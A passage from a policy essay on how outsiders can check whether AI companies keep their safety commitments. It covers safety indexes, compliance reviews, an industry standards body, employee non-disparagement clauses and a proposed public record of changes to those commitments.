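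Axios objected that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panel's reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel more sceptical of catastrophic risk might have given higher grades for existential safety, where the best was a D+. Reviewers' opinions matter less when they assess whether a company has published a safety framework.

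Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies with open-weight models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it doesn't excuse Mistral for failing to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

Another weakness is that the four companies that did not answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received the four lowest scores. Companies that neglect safety may also ignore surveys, or these four may have lost credit for unpublished work by not responding, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

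The Future of Life Institute hopes the Index will create reputational pressure. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the Index was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he has an interest in thinking so. Judging by the grades, the pressure seems limited. Anthropic got a C+ in December 2025, dropped its pause commitment in February and got another C+ in July. A company can evidently drop its most demanding promise without lowering its overall grade if it does well in other areas. A separate list of the promises each company has kept, weakened or dropped would make such changes harder to offset.

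Monitors can also lose funding or interest. The institute has published four editions since November 2024 and expanded its coverage from six companies to nine, but it relies on unpaid reviewers. Other efforts have been less regular. Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments once. The Midas Project graded companies on the Seoul pledge in early 2025. It was still active a year later, when it accused OpenAI of breaking California law, but that doesn't show it kept its Seoul tracker up to date. Funders who want to know whether promises last should pay for several years of monitoring up front.

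### Compliance reviews and an industry standards body

A compliance reviewer with access to internal records can check whether a company ran the tests it describes, which a monitor relying on published documents can't do. Anthropic has an outside party check every year whether it has followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. This guards against Anthropic failing to do what it promised, but the company could avoid a bad result by relaxing a procedure before the review.

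Anthropic must also have an outsider review a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewer considers whether the redacted material changes the conclusions. Anthropic argues that broader reviews are not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do them. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help to create such organisations by promising to use them.

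METR's review of the August 2026 report is the best evidence for giving reviewers private access, because readers of the public version couldn't have known that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied faster progress. But one successful review doesn't show that companies will keep inviting reviewers whose findings embarrass them.

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He modeled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees US stockbrokers.

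US law requires most brokers to join the authority, so a broker cannot escape its rules by resigning. AI companies would find this hard to copy without a statute, because a company could leave a voluntary body just before an unwelcome test result. If the companies also paid for the body, they could weaken it by cutting its budget or appointing lenient managers. The companies could discourage departures by paying several years' fees in advance and agreeing to publish the results of any test already under way.

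Other proposals would put evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei has called for outside teams with "employee-like access" who can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept such evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will otherwise slow down only if the industry does. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill that would require embedded evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models, which would bring in experts but also give each company a chance to delay a competitor.

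Testing alone does not oblige a company to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failed test, and a rule that companies must fix the fault. Someone must also be clearly responsible for each step. Without these, she warned, the tests could become "a checkbox exercise".

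### What employees can say

Outsiders can see that a safety team has closed, but usually not how many chips it received, which requests executives refused or what reasons people gave at the time. Deciding whether a measure failed or a sponsor withdrew therefore often depends on accounts from current and former employees. Almost everything known about the Superalignment shortfall came from them.

According to Kahn, OpenAI's separation agreement in 2024 had a strict non-disparagement clause that discouraged departing staff from speaking out about the company. OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. It told employees they would also lose their shares if they refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken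 back anyone's shares and was changing its paperwork.

A clause like this can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Suppose ten people know that a company broke a promise. If each independently has a 30% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If fear of losing their shares cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks out falls to 40%. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence that the company kept its word when people fear losing their shares.

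On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

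Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern, or OpenAI might have enforced a rule against them that it overlooked for others. The text of the rule, the messages to METR and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases would help settle the question. Whatever they show, the case matters for outside review because evaluators learn less if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly.

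Legal protection for employees is still narrow. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, but it probably wouldn't protect a researcher who told a journalist or an evaluator that a team had not received its promised chips, especially if the promise was outside the company's legal framework.

Companies can offer more than the law requires. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its scaling policy and shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have ordinary clearance, so many employees can compare the private and public versions. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A stronger promise would expressly allow current and former staff to discuss whether the company had kept its public safety commitments, with exceptions only for details that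 would help an attacker or reveal specific trade secrets.

### A public record of every change

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if companies recorded seven things whenever they changed a safety commitment. The example uses the same invented company that promised a safety team 100 units of computing power.

| Entry | Example | What it helps outsiders to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | "The team will receive 100 units in 2027" | What the company had promised |
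| New text | "The team will receive 40 units in 2027" | Whether the change weakens the promise |
| Reason | The company needs the hardware for a new product | Whether this is a withdrawal |
| Evidence | The team has received 8 units so far, and no review has found fault with its research | Whether the measure had a fair test |
| Replacement | None for the missing 60 units | Whether anyone will do the remaining work |
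| Approver | The chief executive, over the safety committee's objection | Who is answerable, and whether anyone disagreed |
| Notice period | 90 days, ending on 1 October | Whether people can object before the change takes effect |

Publishing the old and new texts would expose silent edits like those Zhu found. The notice period would go further than California's law, which lets a company publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it. It would also have given outsiders time to question Anthropic's May 2025 decision to narrow its security standard days before the company had to meet it. Companies should be able to skip the notice period in an emergency, but only to strengthen a safeguard. A company that wants to weaken one could wait out the notice period, or publish its reasons and have its board approve a shorter period.

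A sponsor could still write a bland reason or leave out awkward evidence. That would be harder if the head of the affected team had to sign the entry or attach a dissent, and could dissent without penalty. The record would also not show when a company stopped keeping a promise without changing its wording, so it would have to include regular figures on what the company had delivered, even in quarters when the text had not changed.
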